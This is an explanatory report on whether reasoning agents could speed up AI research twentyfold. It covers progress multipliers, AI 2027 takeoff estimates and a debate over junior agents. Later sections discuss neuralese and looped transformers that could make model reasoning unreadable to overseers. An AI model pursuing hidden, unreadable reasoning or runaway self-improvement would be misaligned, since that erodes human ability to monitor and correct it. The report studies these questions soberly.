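# Whether chain-of-thought reasoning agents can accelerate AI research by twenty times or more

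## What would a twentyfold speedup of AI research mean?

AI research is the work of finding better ways to build and train AI systems. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of it. The companies that develop the most capable models now use them for much of their programming and some of their research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with staff of those companies, reports that each new generation of models takes on tasks that previously needed a person. Some researchers think this could speed up AI research to twenty times the pace people could manage alone, because software can work faster than a person and run in many copies. Others expect a far smaller gain, because experiments still take time and computing power. The disagreement is hard to follow unless it is clear what "twenty times faster" refers to. It can describe how quickly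 one programmer finishes an afternoon's work or how quickly a whole company makes progress, and a large gain in the first can go with a modest gain in the second.

### Language models, chains of thought and agents

A language model is a program that produces text. Developers first run a very large body of writing through a network of simple calculating units and adjust the strength of the connections between the units whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, this stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. In a second stage, post-training, developers reward the model for good output, such as a correct answer in mathematics or code that works. Both stages use computing power, or compute, and so does every answer the finished model gives.

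Newer reasoning models write out their working before they answer, whereas older models answered at once. This written working is called the chain of thought, and the model reads it as it continues, so earlier steps can guide later ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until somebody grinds it and sits dry until somebody drowns it. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and justified every line. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on the coffee bean. The chain of thought uses extra compute for every question and sometimes wanders or repeats itself, but it has brought large gains in mathematics, programming and science.

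A reasoning agent is a language model that reasons in a chain of thought and acts in a loop with tools, such as a code editor and a terminal for running programs. A model on its own only produces text, so developers connect it to these tools through software called scaffolding.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a very small version of such a loop for AI research. The agent edits a single file, about 630 lines long according to *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), that trains a small language model on one chip. After each change, the agent trains the model for a few minutes and checks a score for how well it handles text outside its training data. It keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise restores the old version, repeating this hundreds of times without supervision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the method's success to this single, unambiguous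 score, where lower is better.

### The steps of AI research

In Karpathy's loop a person had already done part of the research, by deciding what to improve and how to measure it. The full process is longer. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work for the research group Epoch AI, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe much the same sequence. ("R&D" is research and development.)

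A researcher might suspect that a language model would learn more from the same text if the text came in a better order. The first step is choosing this question over dozens of others. That takes up little of the working week, but Owen found that it matters a great deal to how productive a project is. The researcher then designs an experiment, deciding how large a model to train, what to compare it with, and which result would count against the idea. Next, somebody has to write the code, prepare the data and fix bugs. Running the experiment can be as simple as starting the program, but a large run spreads over many machines and needs to be monitored, and repaired while it is running if something fails. Finally, the researcher has to work out whether the new order helped or some other setting happened to suit it. The answer usually prompts another experiment.

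An idea that works in small runs still has to work at full size. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes how a company tests ideas at increasing scale. Individual researchers debug their ideas in tiny runs, teams test the better ones in small runs, and only the most promising go on to larger tests and finally to the company's main training run. The main run uses most of the compute, and the teams divide the rest. The share used to test ideas is the experimental compute.

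Toner and colleagues divide these steps between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which project gets the compute. Engineers write the code, keep the runs going and fix what breaks. The scientists' skill at choosing problems and experiments and drawing the right conclusions is called research taste. All eight of Owen's interviewees expected automation over the following five years to centre on coding and debugging, and at the July 2025 workshop coding was among the areas where AI appeared most useful.

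Agents have since handled more of the cycle in small settings. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents a fixed task, score and time limit, then left them to propose hypotheses, edit the training code, launch the runs and learn from the results, including crashes. In one case, an agent found that a slow routine was holding up the training of a small language model and switched the code to a faster one. Later agents read the record of that run, saw that training now finished early, and used the remaining time to train on more text, which raised the score. This was a real sequence of hypothesis, test and follow-up, but it was engineering within limits that people had set. Ning and colleagues note that their agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as new as the original Transformer,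 the network design behind today's language models.

### Five quantities that share one name

Time per task is the easiest speedup to notice. A machine learning researcher at the July 2025 workshop said that on well-chosen tasks, AI models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. That comparison leaves out every task he did not give to the models.

Uplift per person takes in the whole working week: how many times more does somebody get done with AI tools than without them? Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, worked this out for Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose that coding used to fill half of a researcher's time, that everything else goes no faster than before, and that research output follows a standard formula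 from economics:

output = (code)^0.5 × (everything else)^0.5

Eight times the code then gives the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times the research. Even this assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and people use AI to make things they would never have bothered to build by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5 times, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

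Total research labour is all the work that an organisation's staff and agents can do. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes two ways it can grow. In a fourfold serial acceleration, every employee does four hours' work in each hour. In a fourfold parallel acceleration, the company has four times as many people of the same quality. Redwood Research considers the parallel kind much less useful. Extra colleagues can start more projects, but they cannot interpret an experiment before somebody has run it.

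The progress multiplier measures the results of research rather than the amount of work done. It is how many times faster algorithmic progress runs with AI help than without, where algorithmic progress means any improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier by comparing two versions of the same leading company. The first uses its latest AI systems to speed up its research. The second can't use any AI newer than 2024 to speed up its research, but it can still run experiments on newer models and use them to generate training data. Neither can add much training compute. If the second company needs N weeks to match the progress the first makes in one week, the multiplier is N.

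The multiplier rises more slowly than labour because the experimental compute stays the same. Redwood Research guesses that algorithmic progress is roughly proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, at least for increases of less than thirtyfold. Four times the serial labour would then give a multiplier of about 2.15. The exponents are uncertain, and Redwood Research also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. With those, the same fourfold increase would give 1.5 or 2.6.

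Overall capability progress, the last of the five, also counts the growth in training compute. METR (2025) combines algorithmic progress and compute growth in a measure called effective compute. A model trained with twice the compute, using algorithms that need only half as much for the same performance, has four times the effective compute. AI help with research speeds up algorithmic progress but not compute growth. Redwood Research attributes two thirds of progress to algorithms, so the 2.15 multiplier it derives from a fourfold gain in labour becomes an overall speedup of about 1.75.

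The uplift researchers would need to double the speed of AI progress depends on what counts as progress. Kwa calculates that an uplift of about 3.5 would double the speed of AI research at Anthropic, while Redwood Research estimates that a doubling requires about 5.3. Both use the same exponents, but Kwa's figure is for research progress, and Redwood's is for all progress, including the part that comes from bigger training runs.

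Employees' reported productivity can rise much more than the pace of AI progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives two results from METR's autumn 2026 study of Anthropic's internal data. Employees with access to the best internal model reported being on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, while the company's benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The gap is partly due to the figures measuring different things, since Redwood Research's formula converts a 12-fold productivity gain into overall progress only about three times as fast. The figures also cover different periods, because the 12 describes the newest model and the 1.9 is an average over a year of weaker ones. Employees probably also exaggerated their gains. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated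 the staff polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because a gain for individuals is not the same as an acceleration of the whole company.

### Twenty times, in days and in capability

From here on, "twenty times" means a progress multiplier of 20, so algorithmic progress that would take a year without AI help would take about 18 days. The multiplier suits the question because algorithms are the part of AI progress that agents can change quickly. A company can use a better training method almost at once, whereas a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity.

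A multiplier of 20 does not make AI systems improve twenty times as fast. Say that half of the growth in capability comes from algorithms and half from growing compute, and that compute keeps growing at its old pace. Then

overall speedup = 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 = 10.5

Gains from better algorithms and larger training runs add when they are counted in doublings of effective compute. Suppose each supplies one doubling a year, for a total of two. At a multiplier of 20, algorithms supply 20 doublings a year and training runs still supply one. The new total of 21 doublings a year is 10.5 times the original rate.

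The even split between algorithms and training compute is an assumption, though Kokotajlo and Lifland also attribute about half of current progress to training compute. With Redwood Research's figure of two thirds for algorithms, the overall speedup rises to 13.7, and with one third it would fall to 7.3. On the even split, making overall progress twenty times faster would require a multiplier of 39, so anyone who promises "twenty times faster AI progress" may be claiming nearly twice the speedup that this report means by the phrase.

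### A speed at one moment and a speed that lasts

A multiplier describes the pace of research at one moment. Redwood Research's formula gives instantaneous progress and sets aside diminishing returns, the tendency of each improvement to take more effort than the last. The imaginary company without AI help starts from wherever the real one has reached, so it too would be slow if the easy ideas were gone. The multiplier can therefore stay high while advances arrive more slowly than they did before. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate, with enormous uncertainty, that people alone would need 19 years to get from an AI that equals the best human researchers to one that far surpasses them. At a constant multiplier of 25, that would still take nine months.

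The speedup can also rise, if each better AI makes the next improvement easier to find. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) simulates AI research as it is automated. In some runs, AI that has just matched the best human researchers leads within months to systems far beyond any human expert. In others, the acceleration fades until more compute becomes available. How long the speedup lasts therefore matters as much as its peak. A multiplier of 20 that held for three weeks would produce a little over a year of unaided algorithmic progress, and one that held for two years would produce forty years of it.

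## Why do some researchers expect a speedup of twenty times or more?

The case for a very large speedup starts with how many researchers a company could have once AI can do the whole job. A human researcher takes decades to train and works limited hours at a roughly fixed speed, but a company can run as many copies of a trained AI model as its chips allow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if AI could do expert-level research and cost no more to run than today's systems, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

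Estimates of this kind multiply four things:

research labour = number of copies × speed × hours worked × quality

### A workforce of 50,000, each thirty times faster

AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, follows an imaginary leading AI company through the year 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote their takeoff forecast to support it. They give the company computing power equal to 10 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that most AI developers used in 2023 and 2024, and assume that it spends 5% of this on running research agents. That is enough for 200,000 copies of a model, each writing about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. An agent may use several copies at once, for instance to make several attempts at a problem, so Kokotajlo and Lifland count the 200,000 copies as 50,000 agents. Each completes tasks 30 times as fast as the best human researcher.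 In working time,

50,000 agents × 30 = 1,500,000 researchers

The agents work at 30 times human speed and outnumber the company's expected human researchers by about 30 to 1, so labour grows 30 × 30 = 900-fold. Kokotajlo and Lifland remembered only after making their estimate that agents can also work through nights and weekends, which could arguably raise the effective speed from 30 times human to 60 or 100. The 900-fold figure also leaves out quality, since every agent would match the best researchers, whereas human researchers vary in ability.

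Running each copy faster leaves room for fewer copies on the same chips. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, another supplement to the scenario, works through this trade-off for 1,000 specialised chips running a very large model. To write each token, the chips have to read the whole model from memory. If hundreds of copies share each reading, the chips can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second. If only ten copies share it, and the model is spread over ten chips, each copy writes 1,350 tokens per second, but the chips can run only 1,000 copies. The faster arrangement produces less than a tenth as much text in total. Dean guesses that the company would settle in between, with about 300,000 copies at 20 times human thinking speed. These figures all measure text per second, so comparing them with human thinking speed assumes that an agent can think as well in writing as a researcher can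 in their head.

### From 900 times the labour to 25 times the progress

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect far less than 900 times the progress, because the chips available for experiments do not multiply along with the researchers. They attach a progress multiplier to each of four milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the company's best engineer, 30 times faster | 5 |
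| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human researcher, 30 times faster | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research at a level vastly above the best human's | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, at a level vastly above the best human's | 2,000 |

On these figures, automating all the coding would make research about five times as fast, a quarter of the way to twenty. Code would appear about 100 times as fast, but experiments would run no faster, so most of the gain would come from using the chips better. At present a company divides its chips among several teams, because a single team would leave them idle while it wrote code. A team that had all the chips instead of a fifth might go only 1.5 times as fast. If code took almost no time to write, the team could start each experiment soon after the last one finished and go about five times as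 fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this flexibility in using chips speeds up research by 1.5 to 3 times. They add smaller gains from cheaper experiments, fewer wasted runs and more informative tests, arrive at 5.8, and settle on 5. In their updated *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), the same forecasters expect less speedup before full automation than they did here.

The 25 for a superhuman AI researcher comes from a chain of guesses:

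7 (speed) × 3 (numbers) × 2.5 (quality) × about 0.5 (lack of variety) ≈ 26

The 7 allows for the shortage of compute. Researchers who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own work. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers had estimated how fast their work would go with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60% of the current pace. Research at leading companies needs more compute than theirs, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, and they extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times the speed at 22% of the effectiveness is about 7. (Their formula actually gives 26%, and therefore nearly 8.)

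The factor of 3 is their estimate of how much 30 times as many researchers could speed up research when compute is short. To estimate the effect of researcher quality, they asked eight current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everybody were as good as the company's best people instead of its median ones. The median answer was 6.25 times, but they used its square root, 2.5, because a real company already has some of its best people. The last factor is a penalty because copies of one model share blind spots. The uncertainty in these factors gives a 90% range of 8 to 139.

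A second method gave nearly the same result. In a survey from March 2024, five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined 30 AI copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast. They estimated that this would speed up overall AI progress by 1.5 to 20 times, with an average of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average to convert it to algorithmic progress, multiplied by the same 2.5 for quality, and got about 24. A third method, which multiplied a longer list of separate gains, gave 417, but they set that result aside because it felt too high.

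The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it looks because both figures include the factor of 2.5 that came from the same eight people. Without it, both would be about 10, so whether full automation gives a speedup of 25 or 10 depends heavily on whether AI matches the best researchers' judgement as well as working faster than they do. The two highest multipliers are even more speculative. The figure of 250 is based on the assumption that skill at choosing and interpreting experiments can rise far above the human range and keep speeding up research at the rate those eight people reported within that range.

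### Three companies with the same compute

The survey answers are guesses about a situation nobody has experienced. In their 2025 thought experiment, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland start with a question that may be easier to judge: how much progress would a company lose if its researchers were slower and fewer? They compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute.

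| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Mixed, as at a leading company that hired quickly | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
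| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. It has the same 10 million chips as NormalCorp, but the chips don't run any faster, so the researchers get only a fiftieth as much computing per hour of their own time. For them, this is like having 200,000 chips for 50 years.

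Greenblatt and Lifland think NormalCorp could match the algorithmic progress SlowCorp makes in its week in at most a tenth of its own year, or about five weeks. If so, NormalCorp is at least ten times as productive as SlowCorp with the same compute. AutomatedCorp has a similar advantage over NormalCorp, with 50 times as long to work and more and better researchers, so it should be at least ten times as productive as NormalCorp. Their best guess is about 20 times, though they do not calculate it.

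Someone who thinks SlowCorp would do almost as well as NormalCorp, because it has just as much compute, can consistently expect little from AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland are challenging people who expect SlowCorp to do much worse but still expect automation to change little. Chan, Winter and colleagues argue more cautiously that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast. They take this as a reason to expect substantial gains from automation, but don't estimate how large.

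### Is gaining speed worth as much as losing it costs?

Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge that if today's AI companies already have a sensible balance of researchers and chips, taking researchers away could do great damage while adding them did little good. In their example from farming, a farmer with a hundredth of the water will grow much less wheat, but a hundred times the water on the same land will hardly help.

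These researchers doubt that the present balance between compute and talent is special. The compute used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet appeared, and 2025, and they see no sign that research works only within a narrow range of compute. Companies also cannot buy as much talent as they want, because no salary will get them an employee who thinks 50 times as fast.

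A commenter in the forum discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* pointed out that the field had years to adapt to that growth, while SlowCorp has no time to adapt. Its researchers suddenly have 625,000 chips each and a week to use them, when a normal large training run takes longer than a week. If researchers had always been this scarce, companies would have automated routine tests long ago and designed training runs to finish in a day. That version of SlowCorp would still be slower than a real company, but the commenter could not guess by how much. This is a serious problem for the argument, because the estimate for AutomatedCorp depends on a confident guess about SlowCorp.

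Greenblatt and Lifland do correct for some differences. They suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks instead of one, since people lose time getting started. Because research is hard to divide among more people, they also treat AutomatedCorp's 50-fold staffing advantage over NormalCorp as about as useful as NormalCorp's fivefold advantage over SlowCorp (50^0.3 and 5^0.7 are both about 3).

They then imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people, whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones, and who have as much compute as we do. The aliens might conclude that compute was holding them back and that faster minds would help little. If SlowCorp would do badly, the aliens are wrong, and human researchers could be making the same mistake. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that, without evidence about where human researchers stand, we should expect similar gains from each step. That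 is a reasonable assumption until there are real measurements. A company could vary the amount of labour on its projects and record the results to learn whether extra labour had stopped helping. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that such experiments could settle the matter.

### What could a researcher do with one chip?

AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times less compute per researcher than NormalCorp, and running the researchers takes about a fifth of its compute. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that algorithms would have improved enough by then to make small experiments much more useful. Training a model about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, might then take 15,000 chip-hours. A hundred researchers who pooled their chips could do that in a week of their own time, or a little over three hours of real time. This would mean running about 4,500 chips at once, so the training would have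 to divide well across many machines.

Researchers with time to spare can also get more out of each experiment. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that agents could put 30 times as much thought into designing each experiment, watch each run and stop it once they had their answer. Other agents could work on theory, which needs few chips. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a co-author of the scenario, argues that many small gains like these would compound.

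None of this helps with ideas that only work in large models. One participant in the *Slow corporations* discussion doubted that any number of experiments on GPT-2, a model from 2019, could have led to today's reasoning models, because GPT-2 was too weak to learn to reason. If progress depends on experiments close in size to the largest training runs, AutomatedCorp's 200,000 researchers would have to wait for the same few runs.

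Another participant suggested that the company could aim for a smaller final model, trained with about a thousandth of the compute, so that it could run many experiments close to full size. The participant estimated that this would sacrifice a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The company could make up four years in about ten weeks, but only if its research at the smaller size had a multiplier of 20.

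### Would fast, cheap junior agents be enough?

Greenblatt and Lifland's figure of 20 is for AI that can do every part of the research. In January 2025, Greenblatt argued that much less capable AI might still bring a large gain, in a comment on *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay by the software engineer Steve Newman. He imagined junior employees who cost almost nothing and work ten times as fast as people, around the clock. They would write and debug code, monitor experiments, check designs before launch and present the results clearly. He thought this could plausibly be worth as much as making all of a company's researchers ten times as fast, and gave a 20% chance that AI would bring a gain of that size by January 2027.

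Greenblatt's claim was about labour, not the pace of progress. Under Redwood Research's formula, ten times the labour speeds up progress by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5. So even if Greenblatt was right about junior agents, they would leave a company well short of a twenty-fold speedup.

Newman doubted that the agents would provide even the tenfold gain in labour. If AI makes somebody ten times as fast at half of their work, the other half still takes as long, so the overall gain is less than twofold. A tenfold gain would require automating at least 90% of the job, including many awkward tasks that depend on experience and judgement. Somebody would also have to assign and check the work. Newman had sometimes found that managing junior developers took longer than doing the job himself, and he did not think he had ever led a team that produced more than about five times what he could alone.

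Greenblatt replied that researchers could change what they work on. Suppose two lines of research are equally promising, and AI speeds up one thirtyfold and the other not at all. Researchers could move to the faster one and perhaps gain more than tenfold overall. Managing agents would also differ from managing people, because a manager could train one agent for a month and then copy it as often as needed. At ten times human speed, that agent would get ten months of experience in the month.

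Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thought AI companies were not held back by a lack of engineers. They had plenty of money and would already have hired more mid-level engineers if they needed them. Their chips were already in constant use, and agents would take some of that compute away from experiments. In his view, the most valuable work was deciding which ideas deserved a large, expensive test, and that depended on a few senior people. He expected a twofold speedup at most.

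In response to the point about compute, Greenblatt calculated that fifty copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of the time, each running for a quarter of the day, would cost about $400,000 a year, comparable to one employee's salary. On hiring, he argued that no company could recruit good engineers who worked ten times as fast and around the clock. He also regretted using the word "junior", because he meant agents at least as good at engineering as a typical new employee of an AI company, though with less knowledge of its projects.

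Ruthenis agreed that the dispute depended on whether existing methods could produce agents that do most of an AI company's engineering on their own, and whether fast, cheap engineering would then greatly increase the company's total research labour. Later evidence favours Greenblatt on the first question. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with only broad direction from people, and by August it did 26%. On the second question, Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold productivity gain in autumn 2026. That would be larger and earlier than Greenblatt predicted, but it comes from the polls that METR considered very weak evidence.

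## Does reasoning in written text limit what such agents can do?

The workforce estimates depend on agents being able to think well enough in writing, though some researchers long expected that AI would need a faster and richer way of thinking than text before it could do original research. If they were right, a twentyfold speedup would require a different kind of model.

### How writing adds computation

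Today's language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The most capable models have around 100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. To produce a token, the model passes the text so far through the layers in order. Each layer works on the output of the one before it, and the last layer gives the next token. Every token gets the same number of steps, however hard the question is. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that researchers call this limit the model's depth, and that even the best models cannot solve a complex problem in a single pass.

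*On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* compares reasoning without written text to multiplying 8,734 by 6,892 without paper. The first step, 8,734 × 2 = 17,468, is easy, but you have to remember the result while you work out the next one. With paper, you can write it down and forget it until you need it. Similarly, a model can write down an intermediate result and use it in its next pass. A model with 100 layers that writes a 1,000-token chain of thought can do up to 100,000 layers of work in sequence.

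When the model processes a new token, each layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, as well as the written text. But a conclusion that the top layer reaches can return to the bottom layer only as a token.

Complexity theorists have proved that writing makes a difference in principle. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and you have to work out where it ends up after a long list of swaps. Unless a widely held conjecture is false, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this in one pass for lists of every length. A transformer with a chain of thought can write down where the ball is after each swap. If the chain can grow with the problem, transformers can solve everything that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. These theorems show that suitable connection strengths exist, but not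 that training will find them.

### Three minutes without writing

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and tool use. They used prompts and output format restrictions to stop the models from writing any reasoning before the answer. For each model, they estimated how long people need for questions that the model gets right half the time. They used measured human times for some benchmarks and estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for others.

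GPT-5.5 reached about three minutes. This time horizon has doubled every 373 days, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. If the trend continues, it will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Ward and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound, because reasoning models are not used to answering immediately and might do better with other prompts.

One newer result is far above the trend. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a horizon of around 30 minutes on mathematics without a chain of thought. The institute had little time for the test and warned that Astra might have seen some of the questions in training.

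Models that can reason in writing have improved much faster. METR's time horizon for agents on software tasks, now measured in hours, doubled every 182 days in the study that Ward and colleagues use for comparison. That rate gives a 16-fold increase over two years, while the 373-day doubling time without written reasoning gives less than a fourfold increase. The two sets of tasks differ, so the horizons are not directly comparable, but the trends separated only after GPT-4. Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning. Without it, today's agents could make quick judgements but could not complete a research project.

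### From tokens per second to thinking speed

A chain-of-thought agent writes tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it. Its writing speed therefore limits how fast it can reason. To compare its speed with a person's, we need to know how many tokens match a second of human thinking.

Ward and colleagues measured the difficulty of their questions in a second way, by counting the reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, needed to answer them. GPT-5.5's limit without writing was about 1,500 tokens on this scale and three minutes on the human one. Dividing one by the other gives

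1,500 tokens ÷ 180 seconds ≈ 8 tokens per second of human thought

Kokotajlo and Lifland's imaginary agents write 400 tokens per second. At 8 tokens for each second of human thought, they would think about 50 times as fast as a person. This conversion is rough because the 1,500 tokens come from o3-mini's shortest successful attempt out of eight, and the questions were much shorter than a research problem. An agent that tries approaches that fail and checks its work might write five times as much, or 40 tokens for each second of human thought. The table applies both rates to the agents' 400 tokens per second and to the speeds of the slow and fast chip arrangements that Dean considered.

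| Writing speed, tokens per second | Thinking speed at 8 tokens per human second | Thinking speed at 40 tokens per human second |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 6 times human | about human |
| 400 | 50 times human | 10 times human |
| 1,350 | 170 times human | 34 times human |

These speeds apply only while the agent is thinking, not while it waits for an experiment.

Long reasoning can also exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. At 8 tokens per second, eight hours of human thought comes to about 230,000 tokens. A model with a limit of a million tokens would reach it after a little over four such days, and would then have to continue from notes or a summary that leaves things out. The model also has to look back over more text for each new token, so later tokens take more computation than early ones.

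Even so, writing out that day of thinking would cost only $2.30 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Repeated attempts and rereading could multiply that cost many times and still leave it below a researcher's daily pay.

The least certain limitation is the information lost in writing. A model that chooses among 100,000 possible tokens can convey log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, with each one. Inside the model, the layers pass along vectors of several thousand numbers. AI 2027 estimated that sending such a vector to the next step instead of a token could carry more than 1,000 times as much information. Much of that information may be of no use to the next step, so relying on text need not make thinking 1,000 times worse.

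### Was text too expensive or too weak for original research?

In 2023, early agents such as AutoGPT, which repeatedly prompted a language model to plan and carry out a task, regularly got stuck. Some AI safety researchers accepted that reasoning in text might turn a language model into a general problem solver, but they expected this to take a prohibitive amount of compute and thought a new kind of model would reach that ability first. Others replied that better memory and planning might take only about ten times as many calls to the model as simple prompting, which a large project could afford. But some of them suspected that agents trained on human writing would advance only slowly beyond human ability.

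Results from 2026 are strong evidence against the view that text is too weak a medium for advanced reasoning. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, appeared in November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi mentions a version of the proof that came via Claude and is written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Outside mathematics, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that reasoning models now carry out research projects and are starting to push the boundaries of science. He knows the company's unpublished results but also has an interest in how people see them.

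Mathematics may make these models look more capable than they are, because a program can check whether a proof is valid. Pachocki acknowledges that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. The ability to choose which AI experiment deserves a month of computing time is hard to measure. The mathematical results show that a model can reach new and difficult conclusions through text, but they are weaker evidence of whether it can develop good research taste.

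### The case for leaving text behind

Latent reasoning would pass on a model's thoughts as vectors, without first turning them into words. AI 2027 describes a version it calls neuralese, in which the model sends the vector from its top layer directly back to its bottom layer and can do so for a long time before writing anything.

The main argument that reasoning in written text limits these agents is that it loses information. People developed language to talk to one another, so it would be a coincidence if it were also the best medium for a machine's internal calculations. Companies also have a financial reason to shorten written reasoning, since they pay for every token and their customers have to wait while the model writes.

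Training is the main obstacle to latent reasoning. When an ordinary transformer trains on the sentence "The cat sat on the mat", every word is already there, so the model can predict all of them in parallel. If each step also needs the vector from the step before, the model has to process the sentence one word at a time, which leaves most of the chips' capacity unused. This matters less in post-training, where a model has to write its answers token by token anyway, and companies now put a much larger share of their compute into that stage. A method that added latent reasoning after ordinary training and needed little compute could avoid most of the inefficiency.

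Reasoning in text also has advantages. The internet has many examples of people working through problems in words, and Astral Codex Ten points out that models learn to use a chain of thought partly from these examples. No comparable collection exists for reasoning in vectors. Words may also make errors easier to correct, because a small error in a vector can grow at every step, while a written "7" doesn't change. Engineers can also read a chain of thought to find out why a model failed.

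AI 2027, published in April 2025, suggested that no leading company had yet adopted latent reasoning in its best models, because the gain was too small to justify the slower training. It guessed that research would change this by April 2027, but allowed that the first AI systems to automate AI research might still think mostly in English that faithfully reflects their reasoning.

Small experiments have given mixed results since then. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka describes one from August 2026 that tested the full-bandwidth transformer, which combines each new token with the final vector from the previous step. A model with a billion parameters wrote shorter reasoning on a mathematics test and was at least as accurate as before. Its reasoning was no longer shorter after the researchers trained it to follow instructions, as developers do with every commercial assistant.

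### What did OpenAI change in Astra?

In September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra with "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer. Hashim writes that the news alarmed AI safety researchers, some of whom saw the design as the start of neuralese. OpenAI has not confirmed the design, but Raschka considers it highly likely that Astra uses it.

A looped transformer sends its intermediate results through some of the same layers again before it writes each token. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small public model that runs its 22 layers twice. This gives it the depth of a 44-layer model with only about half as many weights to store. Fortune (2026) reported that looping can make models considerably cheaper to run. However, Raschka explains that the second pass takes as much computation as 22 new layers would, so looping makes the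 model smaller without reducing the work for each layer.

The measured benefit of looping is modest. *SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and two other organisations, compared looped and ordinary transformers with about the same computation per token, number of parameters and memory use. Looping the middle half of the layers twice saved between 6.8% and 18% of the training compute. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass added too little to justify the extra computation. In another experiment that Raschka describes, looping improved multi-step mathematics but hardly changed how much a model could remember.

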